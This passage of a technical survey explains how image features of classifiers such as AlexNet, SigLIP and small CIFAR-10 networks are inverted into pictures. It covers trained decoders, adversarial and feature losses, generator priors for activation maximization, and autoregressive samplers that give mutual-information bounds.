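The comparison sets five numbers against 995, so it does not show that a low score carries more information than a high one. Both edited lists are also unlike anything the decoder received during training, and the list with 995 zeros is much further from normal than the list with five, which could account for some of the damage. The result of zeroing the five highest scores is more reliable. The decoder can produce nearly the same picture without the scores for AlexNet's five best guesses, so it is not simply reproducing a typical image for the winning class.

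### Training the encoder as well

To estimate how good reconstructions from these layers could be, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same layout. In an autoencoder, the network that computes the features and the network that decodes them train together to minimize pixel error, so AlexNet's own weights could change too.

The autoencoders did much better at the higher layers. They reconstructed pictures almost perfectly from the 9,216 numbers in CONV5. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurry, but far less so than those from the original AlexNet. The number of features and the decoder design were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the gap as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because it is trained to classify images, not reconstruct them.

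This estimate of the lost detail is probably too high. Joint training can adapt the features to the decoder. The original AlexNet features may contain some of the same details in a form that this decoder cannot extract, and those details would count as lost.

The autoencoder results also suggest that a lower pixel error does not by itself mean that a layer holds more information. The error was quite high at CONV1 and lowest at CONV4, even though everything in CONV4 has passed through CONV1, so the CONV1 autoencoder could in principle have kept at least as much. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that CONV1 moves its filters four pixels at a time and then pools, which loses a lot of detail, and that the deeper networks can learn a better image prior to make up for it. Without the four-pixel steps, the error was much lower. If they are right, the improvement from CONV1 to CONV4 came from more knowledge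 of typical images, not more information about the particular photograph.

### Removing values and removing features

Dosovitskiy and Brox next damaged the features before decoding them, to find out which of their properties matter. They tried two kinds of damage:

- Binarization keeps the sign of every feature and gives all non-zero features the same magnitude. In most AlexNet layers rectification has already removed the negative values, so only the pattern of which features are zero and which are not survives.
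- Dropout sets a random half of the features to zero.

In both cases they rescaled the result to its original overall length.

Dropout degraded the reconstructions more than binarization did, even at the layers where AlexNet was trained with dropout. At FC6, binarization hardly changed reconstruction quality, although it reduced the feature vector to 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes.

The exact values at FC6 and FC7 still seem to help indicate which features matter most. When Dosovitskiy and Brox binarized the features and also removed half of them, the quality fell substantially if they removed a random half, but only slightly if they removed the half with the smallest values. The autoencoders, by contrast, were highly sensitive to either kind of damage. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the yes-or-no code arises from training on classification with dropout.

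These tests have an advantage over a single reconstruction because the decoder and its image prior stay the same before and after the damage, so a change in the picture can be attributed to the features. But if the picture does not change, this shows only that this decoder did not use what was removed. For example, the exact values at FC6 could record the positions of small details, but a decoder that already blurred those details would show no difference.

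### Pictures from features that no photograph produced

A decoder returns a picture for any list of numbers, including lists that AlexNet never computed. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this to reveal the decoder's prior. They recorded the values of each feature over 4,096 images, then drew a new value for every feature independently, keeping the usual share of zeros. The resulting lists contain realistic values in unrealistic combinations, because the features of a real photograph depend heavily on each other.

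The decoded pictures had low contrast at first, and doubling all the features corrected that. Pictures from CONV5 looked like abstract art, while those from the fully connected layers looked more like blurry photographs. There was no original scene, so the realism had to come from the decoder, and it was greatest at the layers from which reconstruction is hardest. Random features decoded by the autoencoders looked much less natural, so Dosovitskiy and Brox infer that reconstructing images from AlexNet's features takes a strong image prior.

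The layers also differed when the decoder received a mixture of two photographs' features. An equal mixture of CONV5 features produced one picture laid over the other, like a double exposure. With FC6 features, one image changed smoothly into the other as the mixture shifted. When a single FC8 output was switched on and the rest were set to zero, the decoder produced an image that resembled an average of all photographs of the corresponding class more than a typical member of it. These images were roughly interpretable for some classes but not for others.

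### Separate inverse modules for transformers

Most of these experiments use AlexNet, which has eight layers. Many later vision systems are transformers, which cut an image into small square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and exchange information between patches at every layer. They can have dozens of layers and far more weights than AlexNet, so training a full decoder for every layer takes a great deal of computation.

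In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2026; preprint December 2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training separate inverse modules for different parts of the network. Each module only has to recover its part's input, and several layers can share the modules closer to the image. They applied the method to the Detection Transformer (DETR), which finds objects and draws boxes around them, and to the Vision Transformer, and showed how people can interpret the reconstructions from both.

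A chain of inverses can fail where a direct decoder does not. Suppose a network computes a number h from a picture and then computes h². In the training pictures, h is equally often 1 and −1, and the brightness is 1 in both cases. Squaring removes the sign, so a module trained on squared error to recover h from h² = 1 does best by outputting the average, 0. The next module has to turn h = 0 into a brightness, but no training picture produced that value, so its output could be anything. A direct decoder would return the correct brightness, 1, every time.

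A chain of averages equals the overall average only in special cases, such as when the module nearest the image is linear. A strange patch in a reconstruction from a deep layer may therefore come from an intermediate average that corresponds to no real image. The blur is also harder to interpret than in Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, where it approximates the uncertainty about the picture.

### Editing features before decoding

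In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) returned to a single direct decoder and squared pixel error. They studied vision encoders, which are networks that compute image features for other programs. Many of these are not classifiers; CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions. The decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the feature grid to full picture size. Training it on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection took between 6 and 24 hours per encoder on three graphics processors.

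They used it for a modern relative of the apple experiment. Suppose someone swaps the red and blue channels of a photograph, so that a blue sky turns orange. Is there one simple operation on the features that has the same effect? At each position, SigLIP2, a later encoder of the CLIP type, computes a vector f of 768 numbers. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for a single matrix Q such that Qf is the vector for the colour-swapped photograph, at every position and for every photograph. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles. Since swapping the channels twice restores the photograph, they also required that applying Q twice change nothing:

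QᵀQ = I and QQ = I.

They fitted Q to 1,024 photographs and their colour-swapped versions, applied it to the features of other photographs, and decoded the results. The pictures were nearly identical to those they got by swapping the colours in the photographs before encoding and decoding them.

The decoder was trained without Q, on photographs with ordinary colours, so the decoder's prior would have favoured blue skies. The orange skies must therefore come from the features, as the blue apple did, and this evidence covers many scenes rather than a single object.

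Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the features of grey photographs to the features of the same photographs in colour. With this map applied, the decoder produced plausible colours for skin, trees, grass and sky. They see this as a sign that the encoder has learned how real-world objects are usually coloured. But the map was fitted using colour photographs, so the link between grass and green may come from the map. In that case, the encoder only has to distinguish grass from other things in a way that a linear map can use. As with HOG, the green is invented detail, because a grey photograph does not determine it.

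### Does the ranking measure the encoder or the decoder?

Allakhverdov and colleagues also trained a decoder for each of a range of encoders and ranked the encoders by how well the decoders reconstructed photographs. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, the version published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, treats this "reconstructability" as a proxy for the information an encoder retains. Encoders with higher image resolution did better, as did those trained both to match images with captions and to do tasks about the image itself, such as filling in hidden patches.

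The most careful comparison by Allakhverdov and colleagues is between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture and were compared at equal resolutions. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden patches and match its own earlier outputs. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels. The training data differed somewhat, as SigLIP used English text and SigLIP2 used many languages, but this alone seems unlikely to make a picture easier to rebuild.

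The encoders in the wider ranking differ in input size and number of features as well as training, so SAM's high place may reflect the size of its input as much as its training. The encoder of SAM, a system that outlines objects, takes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and computes about 3.1 million features for each, while the CLIP encoders take images of 224 × 224 pixels and compute 150,528.

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the decoders on pixel error but ranked the results by how similar the CLIP or SigLIP2 feature vectors of the original and the reconstruction were. The score therefore misses any difference between the images that does not affect those features. Both models also take images only 224 or 256 pixels wide, so larger reconstructions have to be shrunk first. Shrinking averages away many of their small errors, which gives a further advantage to high-resolution encoders.

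SigLIP2 is also both one of the models being compared and one of the models used to score the reconstructions, so its scores could favour reconstructions that keep the kinds of detail it encodes. This is a small concern for the comparison with SigLIP, because SigLIP2's reconstructions also scored higher at every resolution when CLIP was used for scoring. The statistical tests gave extremely small p-values, but they account only for variation between test photographs and don't show whether a different decoder would produce the same order.

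That is the main difficulty, and it follows from the two parts of the expected error. One part is the spread of images that share the same features, which depends only on the encoder. The other is the decoder's shortfall, which may differ between encoders even if every decoder has the same design and training photographs. An encoder that stores colour and position in a simple form can therefore score better than one that stores just as much in a more complicated form. How the features are prepared also matters. Allakhverdov and colleagues rescaled the vector at every position to length 1, which removes any information that an encoder keeps in the lengths.

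They note that the encoder limits how good any reconstruction can be, and that their decoders may do badly on kinds of features that were rare in training. They also argue that the remaining distortions affect all compared reconstructions equally. This is reasonable when they use one decoder to compare two edits of the same encoder's features, as in the colour swap, but their ranking of different encoders depends on it as an assumption.

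The choice of inverter can greatly affect how much information an encoder appears to keep. Onoo and colleagues applied their Deep Image Prior search to a large CLIP encoder, and the reconstructions were unstable and often came out as a single uniform colour, at early layers as well as late ones. Allakhverdov and colleagues inverted a smaller CLIP encoder with a trained decoder and reported distortions much smaller than the picture for every encoder they tried. The encoders differ, so the comparison is loose, but the uniform pictures more likely reflect a failed search than an encoder that discards almost everything.

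## Adding feature and adversarial losses: sharp reconstructions of AlexNet

In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second set of decoders for AlexNet to produce sharp reconstructions. Their first decoders minimized only pixel error, so the best they could produce was a blurry average of the images consistent with the features. The new training objective gave pixel error a small weight and added two terms. One penalizes differences between the classifier features of the reconstruction and those of the original photograph. The other penalizes a reconstruction if another network can distinguish it from a real photograph.

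### Generator, comparator and discriminator

Besides the classifier, training involves three networks:

- The generator G is the decoder. It takes features φ and returns a picture. For FC6 it has three fully connected layers, then six up-convolutions with three ordinary convolutions among them, which enlarge a 4 × 4 grid to 256 × 256 pixels. The first decoders produced only 128 × 128.
- The comparator C computes features from both the reconstruction and the photograph. In most experiments it was AlexNet itself up to CONV5, whose pooled output has 9,216 numbers.
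- The discriminator D takes a picture and returns the probability that it is a real photograph. It trains alongside the generator, on real photographs and on the generator's latest outputs.

The discriminator averages its filters' responses over the whole picture before its last two layers, so it is much more sensitive to unnatural texture than to a strange arrangement of natural-looking parts. In the first version of the paper, from February 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave it the AlexNet features, so it could in principle penalize a realistic picture that did not match those features.

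The generator minimizes

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img,

where, for training photographs xᵢ with features φᵢ,

- L_feat = Σᵢ ‖C(G(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖² is the feature loss,
- L_adv = −Σᵢ log D(G(φᵢ)) is the adversarial loss,
- L_img = Σᵢ ‖G(φᵢ) − xᵢ‖² is the image loss, the same squared pixel error as before.

The adversarial loss comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It is unrelated to training a classifier against small adversarial perturbations. The loss is close to zero when the discriminator D classifies the reconstruction as a real photograph, and it grows without limit as D's output for the reconstruction approaches zero. The discriminator minimizes −Σᵢ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(φᵢ)))], which trains it to distinguish photographs from reconstructions.

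The loss weights were λ_feat = 0.01, λ_adv = 100 and λ_img = 0.000002. They look uneven because the feature and image losses sum squared differences over 9,216 features and 154,587 pixel values per image, while the adversarial loss is a single number. If the squared differences were averaged instead, the equivalent weights would be about 92 for the feature loss and 0.3 for the image loss. Dosovitskiy and Brox included the image loss mainly to stop training from oscillating.

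The apple example shows what the adversarial loss does and why training with it can oscillate. The best possible discriminator gives a picture the value D = p_real / (p_real + p_generated), where the two p's are the picture's probabilities among real and generated images. Suppose again that 70% of apples are red and 30% green. If the generator always outputs the muddy average, D is 0 because no real apple has that colour, and the loss is infinite. If it always outputs red, D is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.41 and the loss is only 0.89. The adversarial loss therefore drives the generator away from the average towards a colour that real apples have. But D is then 1 for green, which the generator never produces, so switching to green would lower the loss further until the discriminator adapted.

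### What fails when a term is missing

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders for FC6 with some of the terms removed and compared the pictures by eye:

| Terms in the loss | Reconstructions from FC6 |
|---|---|
| Image only | Blurry |
| Image and adversarial | Sharp, but with objects that were not in the photograph |
| Image and feature | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | Similar to the full loss, but training is harder to tune |
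| All three | Sharp, with the main content preserved |

Combining the image and adversarial losses without the feature loss fails because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies both, so the generator fills in whatever objects fit the blur. The discriminator has learned what photographs look like in general and makes these pictures sharp, so a sharp reconstruction is not evidence that the layer encodes sharp detail.

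Without the adversarial loss, reconstructions show the same kind of noise as images found by gradient search without a penalty. Nguyen, Clune, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) ran a similar comparison in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, but their images became blurrier rather than noisier. Their loss also matched FC6 features. The balance between pixel and feature losses may explain the difference, since pixel error favours blur while feature error tolerates noise.

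### Pixel error and feature error compared

Dosovitskiy and Brox then measured both kinds of error. The table shows pixel error before the slash and feature error after it, both as percentages of the average distance between two different test photographs. A dash means they did not measure that error.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
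| First decoder (2015) | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| New generator, image loss only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| New generator, full loss | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |
| Full loss, VideoNet as comparator | – | 51 / 57 | – | – |

At FC6, the generator trained on image loss alone has the lowest pixel error and by far the highest feature error. AlexNet's features for the generator's blurry pictures are almost as far from the target as those of an unrelated photograph. Averaging many photographs that share the same features usually produces an image with different features, because it removes edges and textures that AlexNet's early filters respond to. Gradient search minimizes feature error, so it has low feature error but high pixel error.

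A picture could do best on both measures, since the original photograph would score 0 / 0, but the features alone don't identify that photograph. A method that picked at random among the natural images with exactly the same features would have zero feature error. Blau and Michaeli proved that its expected squared pixel error would be twice the minimum, so its distance from the original would be about √2 times the minimum. If 46% is close to the minimum for FC6, this method would score roughly 65 / 0.

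Gradient search has a pixel error of 80%, well above that imaginary score, so ambiguity in the features cannot account for all of its error. It also does worse than always returning the average photograph, which would score about 71%. The search finds preimages, or nearly so, but they are unlike photographs. The full-loss decoder's pixel error of 55% is lower than the imaginary score, but its feature error of 48% means that its pictures are not preimages. It is a compromise between the two goals, and Dosovitskiy and Brox describe it as "fairly good on both metrics".

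The full loss raises the pixel error from 46% to 55%, although the pictures look much better. As with the zebra stripes, pixel error penalizes sharp detail in slightly the wrong place more than blur. The February version contains the same comparison for small autoencoders, which compressed 64 × 64 pictures into 512 numbers. Training on squared pixel error gave a pixel error of 15.3%, while training on the new loss, with AlexNet as the comparator, gave 21.5% and more texture. A simple classifier given only the 512 numbers labelled 34.6% of test pictures correctly with the first loss and 52.3% with the second. So the new loss led the encoder to keep more information about what was in the picture, or at least to keep it in a more accessible form.

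The table also shows that part of the error in the first decoder's blurry reconstructions came from the decoder rather than AlexNet. Both the first decoder and the new generator with image loss alone are trained to minimize squared pixel error when reconstructing images from FC6, yet the error fell from 51% to 46%. The new generator has more layers and produces larger pictures.

Reconstructions from CONV5 look nearly perfect. Those from the fully connected layers keep the colours and positions of large objects, and even those from FC8 look nearly perfect for simple objects and landscapes. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the class scores contain rich information about texture, colour and position. The earlier apple experiment supports this for colour. The evidence for texture is weaker, because the adversarial loss would produce natural-looking texture on a meadow even if the features contained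 no information about it.

### Dogs, drift and a single answer

The decoder produced dogs from the FC7 and FC8 features of one photograph that did not show a dog. The decoder may have introduced them, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and a decoder trained on ImageNet may turn any vaguely furry shape into a dog. But AlexNet may also have given dog classes high scores for that photograph, in which case the reconstructions accurately reflect the classifier's mistake. The reconstructions alone cannot settle this, but AlexNet's logits for the original photograph would help.

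Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested how stable the reconstructions were by repeatedly passing them back through AlexNet and decoding the new features. The pictures began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds, while those from the decoder trained with image loss alone quickly drifted from the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the slower drift as a sign that the reconstructions preserve the important features.

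The test is worse at detecting invented detail. Suppose the features record "apple" but no colour, and the decoder always makes apples red. It would then reconstruct a green apple as a red one. Re-encoding the red apple gives the same features, and decoding them gives the same red apple, so the reconstruction is stable even though its colour is wrong.

A third limitation is that the decoder returns only one picture for each set of features. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that feeding the generator random numbers along with the features does not make it produce different pictures, even when the discriminator also receives the features. Each set of features in the training data comes with only one photograph, and the loss does not reward variety.

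Two of the three terms in fact punish it. If z stands for the random numbers and Ḡ for the average output over all z, then

E‖G(φ, z) − x‖² = ‖Ḡ − x‖² + E‖G(φ, z) − Ḡ‖².

The last term is the variance of the outputs, which is smallest when the generator ignores z. The same holds for the feature loss, with C(G(φ, z)) in place of G(φ, z). The decoder therefore produces a single sharp picture, without even blur to show any ambiguity in the features.

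### AlexNet as its own comparator

Comparing reconstructions from AlexNet's features with the original photographs in AlexNet's own CONV5 layer has an advantage over comparing pixels. The loss still trains the decoder towards an average, but now C(G(φ)) has to match the average of C(x) over all photographs x with features φ. Pooled CONV5 features change much less than pixels when zebra stripes shift slightly, so their average still indicates stripes rather than plain grey.

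Averaging CONV5 features may work no better than averaging pixels when it is uncertain which object is present. With the first decoder, an equal mixture of two photographs' CONV5 features produced something like a double exposure.

Independent evidence supports comparing pictures by deep features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) collected human judgements of which pictures look alike and found that deep features agreed with them much better than pixel distance and other simple formulas did. This held for several networks, including AlexNet, and for networks trained without labels.

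A measure that suits human viewers can still make the evaluation circular when AlexNet is the network being inverted. A reconstruction that matched CONV5 exactly would also match all later layers, so training on this comparator lowers the same feature errors that appear in the table. The drop from 79% to 48% at FC6 comes partly from optimizing something close to the test.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tried other comparators, which helps to separate the two effects. VideoNet has the same layers as AlexNet but was trained on unlabelled video to give frames similar features if they came from the same clip and different features if they didn't. With VideoNet's CONV5 as the comparator, the feature error at FC6 was 57%, so most of the improvement over 79% remains when the comparator has never been trained to classify. AlexNet's FC6 layer and even an AlexNet with random weights also preserved the key content,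 though CONV5 of the trained AlexNet gave the best pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also found that CONV5 worked better than FC6, and explain that matching FC6 encourages the right abstract content at the expense of low-level detail.

The choice of comparator also affects which details come out wrong. In the autoencoder experiments, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that using AlexNet as the comparator tended to corrupt fine structures such as flower petals and the sails of a ship, perhaps because its first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. Exemplar-CNN, a network trained to give the same features when colours change, led to reconstructions with inexact colours. The feature loss does not constrain details to which the comparator is insensitive. The discriminator and the very small image loss determine those details instead, so some can be invented even when the picture otherwise follows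 the features closely.

### The generator as a prior for single neurons

The FC6 generator soon found a second use. A neuron, in this context, is the part of a network that computes one feature, and activation maximization is the search for an image that makes this feature as large as possible. Researchers use such a "preferred input" to guess what the neuron detects. When the search changes pixels freely, it ends in noise, for the same reasons as in feature inversion. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, let it change the generator's input instead:

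1. Start with a list of 4,096 numbers, called the code, in the place of FC6 features.
2. Decode it into a picture with the generator.
3. Pass the picture through the network under study and read off the neuron's value.
4. Use backpropagation through both networks to find how each number in the code affects that value, and adjust the code to raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With y for the code and Φ_h for the value of neuron h, the search looks for

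ŷ = argmax over y of [Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

It also keeps each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs. Both networks stay fixed. The search can reach only pictures the generator can produce, so the generator acts as the image prior.

Generators for FC6 gave the best pictures, while those for convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, even though convolutional layers are better for reconstruction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a CONV5 code describes each region separately, so the search has to coordinate the regions, whereas an FC6 code describes the picture as a whole. The result also fits the earlier finding that random codes for fully connected layers decode into more photograph-like pictures than random codes for CONV5. A decoder for a layer that specifies less about the picture has to learn more about photographs, which makes it a better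 prior.

The same generator also worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places, though the generator had been trained only on ImageNet photographs. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the generator was too closely adapted to AlexNet or the greater depth made the search harder. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) suggests that these generators may suit such searches because their codes resemble the internal features of the networks they visualize.

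A weakness was that searches from different starting codes tended to end in nearly the same picture. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* addressed this with a better prior on the code. Writing h for the code and E for AlexNet up to FC6, each step is

h_new = h + ε₁ (E(G(h)) − h) + ε₂ ∂ log p(class | G(h)) / ∂h + noise.

The ε₂ term changes the code so that the classifier is more likely to assign the decoded picture to the chosen class. The ε₁ term decodes the current code, re-encodes the picture and moves the code towards the result. A code that no photograph would produce changes a lot when it is decoded and re-encoded, so the ε₁ term pulls it towards more realistic codes.

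Nguyen and colleagues measured the prior's own effect by varying ε₁. When they started from a picture of a planetarium, with the class set to "planetarium" and ε₁ = 0, the picture hardly changed over many steps. With a small ε₁, it changed from one planetarium to another. With a large ε₁, it changed into a series of realistic pictures of no particular class, because the prior had overridden the classifier. They chose ε₁ = 0.00001 for image quality and variety. At that setting, a neuron known to respond to faces produced human faces, dog faces and house windows that look a little like eyes. The houses are better evidence about the neuron than another face would be, because nobody would have added them to a set of typical faces.

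### The objection to learned priors

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, place methods for finding preferred inputs on a scale from weak to strong priors. A search with no prior produces noise. At the other end, photographs from a dataset are realistic but may contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects. Learned generators lie close to the photographs. Olah and colleagues write that these generators give the most realistic pictures, but that it may be impossible to tell what came from the network under study and what from the prior. The paper's own pictures come from a search that relies mostly on small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

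If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, we can't tell whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthesized picture is better evidence that the neuron responds to grass. But a learned generator may add grass because lawn mowers in its training photographs usually stood on it.

Nguyen and colleagues had anticipated the general worry and tested it by training three AlexNet-type classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The generator was the same for all three and had never trained on such pictures. It nevertheless produced cut-up objects, swapped colours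 and washed-out detail for neurons of the altered classes.

Another test examined classes whose preferred inputs lacked a clear overall shape, such as "school bus". Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the standard view. These photographs were moved into a separate class, and a new classifier was trained. Its neuron for that class yielded whole buses with wheels and windows. The shape had apparently been missing because the training photographs were varied, not because the generator was unable to produce it.

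In these tests, the generator could produce something unusual when a neuron responded more strongly to it, so the prior does not force every picture to look normal. Faces are an exception, since the generator draws human and animal faces badly even for neurons that detect them. But the tests concern properties that distinguished the altered classes from the ordinary ones, so training encouraged the classifier to encode them. The tests don't show what happens with properties that don't affect the neuron. If grass makes no difference to the neuron's value, removing it doesn't help the search, and the prior will probably supply it.

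In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) accept the objection that a powerful prior is more likely to produce misleading pictures. They add that a prior may favour one network or dataset over another, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. But they defend learned priors on the grounds that hand-written ones are biased too. Penalties on noise affect only local patterns, and a search over pixels can raise the "bell pepper" score by scattering shiny green fragments across the picture. One then cannot tell whether the classifier has learned nothing about whole peppers or the search has taken the easiest route. With a generator that can draw whole peppers, one can test whether the classifier responds to them.

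In their best example, they searched for pictures that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. A strong prior is unlikely to leave out the bird, so this suggested that the captioner relied on branches. To test this without a generator, they used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird.

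Another check is to repeat the search for the same neuron with a different prior. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* does this in monkey visual cortex, running one search with Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator and another with BigGAN, another image generator, during the same recording session. A feature that appears with both generators is less likely to come from either prior. However, two generators trained on similar photographs can share a bias, as the decoders for HOG and SIFT did when they produced matching colours.

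The objection also has a precise form. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a whole distribution of images instead of one best image. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the response of the unit under study. Among all distributions with a given average response, the one closest to p (by a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

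q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly the response counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two images with the same response keep the same relative probability under q as under p. If 70% of lawn-mower photographs show grass and grass does not affect the response, then 70% of the lawn mowers sampled from q stand on grass as well. If grass raises the response by 0.5 and β is 2, the odds of grass increase by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the share rises to 86%. Grass is therefore evidence about the unit only if it appears more often than in ordinary photographs of lawn mowers, and a single picture cannot show that.

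## Decoders that sample many images for one feature vector

Reconstructions of photographs have the same limitation, which a decoder can overcome by sampling many images for one set of features. If an apple stays in the same place across samples but its colour changes, this suggests that the features encode its position and that the classifier is invariant to its colour.

This conclusion holds only if the samples follow the true posterior. A sampler that has collapsed to producing only red apples makes the features appear to record colour when they do not, and one that has not learned to extract colour from the features makes them appear to record less than they do.

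Even samples from the true posterior can agree for a reason unrelated to the classifier. If all fire engines are red, every sample of a fire engine is red whether or not the features encode colour. As with grass and lawn mowers, one therefore has to compare the samples with ordinary photographs. For a detail a that can be expressed as a number, the law of total variance gives

Var(a) = E[Var(a | φ)] + Var(E[a | φ]).

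The left side is the variance over all photographs. The first term on the right is the average variance among samples that share the same features, and the second is the variance of the mean of those samples across feature vectors.

Suppose a is 1 for red apples and 0 for green ones. If 70% of the apples are red, the variance of a is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the features do not record colour, all of this variance is between samples for the same apple. If they record it fully, the samples for any one apple agree, so the whole 0.21 is in the second term. Fire engines that are always red have no variation in colour for the features to explain, so every term is zero.

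### Generating a picture pixel by pixel

Charlie Nash, Nate Kushman and Christopher Williams built a sampling decoder in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They used PixelCNN++, a network that generates images one pixel at a time, and gave it the classifier's features as an additional input. The method relies on the fact that any joint probability is a product of conditional ones:

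p(x | φ) = p(x₁ | φ) · p(x₂ | x₁, φ) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, φ) · …

Sampling follows the same order:

1. Compute the probability of every possible value of the top left pixel, given the features.
2. Draw a value at random from these probabilities.
3. Compute the probabilities for the next pixel, given the features and the pixels drawn so far.
4. Continue from left to right and from top to bottom until the picture is complete.

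Conditioning each pixel on the earlier ones keeps the picture consistent. For example, if the features do not record an apple's colour, the decoder might make its first pixel red with probability 0.7. If that pixel is red, the next one is almost certainly red too. If the decoder drew every pixel from the features alone, the apple would be speckled red and green.

Training minimizes the average of −log q(x | φ) over real pairs of images x and features φ, where q is the decoder's probability. If q must be a Gaussian of fixed width centered on one predicted image, this loss equals squared pixel error up to scaling and a constant. Nash and colleagues therefore kept the principle behind the 2015 decoders but allowed a much wider range of distributions.

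This loss strongly penalizes missing variety. Suppose again that the features don't record the apple's colour. A decoder that gives red a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives red 99% has a loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.39. The loss also requires no separate weight for variety. Xun Huang and colleagues chose such a weight for a GAN decoder, but its samples were still less varied.

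The drawback is that sampling is slow. The network has to generate each pixel before it can compute the next, so even a picture of 32 × 32 pixels takes 1,024 steps. During training, it can compute the probabilities for all pixels at once because the real picture is known.

### A lower bound on the information in a layer

The same probabilities yield an estimate of how much information a layer holds about the image. The entropy H(x) is the average of −log p(x) and measures the uncertainty about the image before the features are known. H(x | φ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*:

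I(x; φ) = H(x) − H(x | φ).

Nobody knows the true p(x | φ), but the decoder's average loss is never smaller than the remaining uncertainty:

−E[log q(x | φ)] = H(x | φ) + E[KL(p(x | φ) ‖ q(x | φ))] ≥ H(x | φ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the decoder's distribution. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Substituting the loss for H(x | φ) gives a lower bound:

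I(x; φ) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x | φ)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The apple's colour has an entropy of 0.61 nats. If the features record the colour perfectly but the decoder gives only 90% probability to the right one, the decoder's loss is 0.11 nats and the bound is about 0.51 nats. The gap of about 0.1 nats is due to the decoder's error, since the classifier has lost no information about the colour.

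Nash and colleagues leave out H(x), which is the same for every layer tested on the same images, so their values are negative and only the differences between layers matter. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference, because one decoder may be closer to the true posterior than the other.

### Digits, house numbers and small photographs

Nash and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). Each classifier had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer called FC3 with 256 features, and ten logits. The classifiers correctly labeled 99.6% of the test images for MNIST, 93.3% for SVHN and 81.6% for CIFAR-10.

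On all three datasets, samples from CONV1 were almost indistinguishable from the originals. CONV2 samples kept the positions and colours of objects but varied in fine detail. FC3 samples varied much more, especially on CIFAR-10, but still kept colours, object structures and textures. On MNIST, even the ten logits preserved the slant and style of the handwriting, so a classifier can recognize digits almost perfectly without discarding how they were written.

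The information bounds dropped by far the most between CONV1 and CONV2, where the sampled images look almost the same, rather than at FC3. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. A layer can lose many nats of information about slight pixel noise and still encode everything a person would mention about the picture.

They also passed the samples back through the classifiers and measured how far the new features were from the target. For comparison, they measured the same distance for the training image whose features were closest to the target. The table gives the average distances over 500 test images.

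| Dataset and layer | One sample | Best of ten samples | Nearest training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CONV2 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, FC3 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| SVHN, CONV2 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| SVHN, FC3 | 0.322 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| CIFAR-10, CONV2 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10, FC3 | 0.739 | 0.579 | 0.528 |

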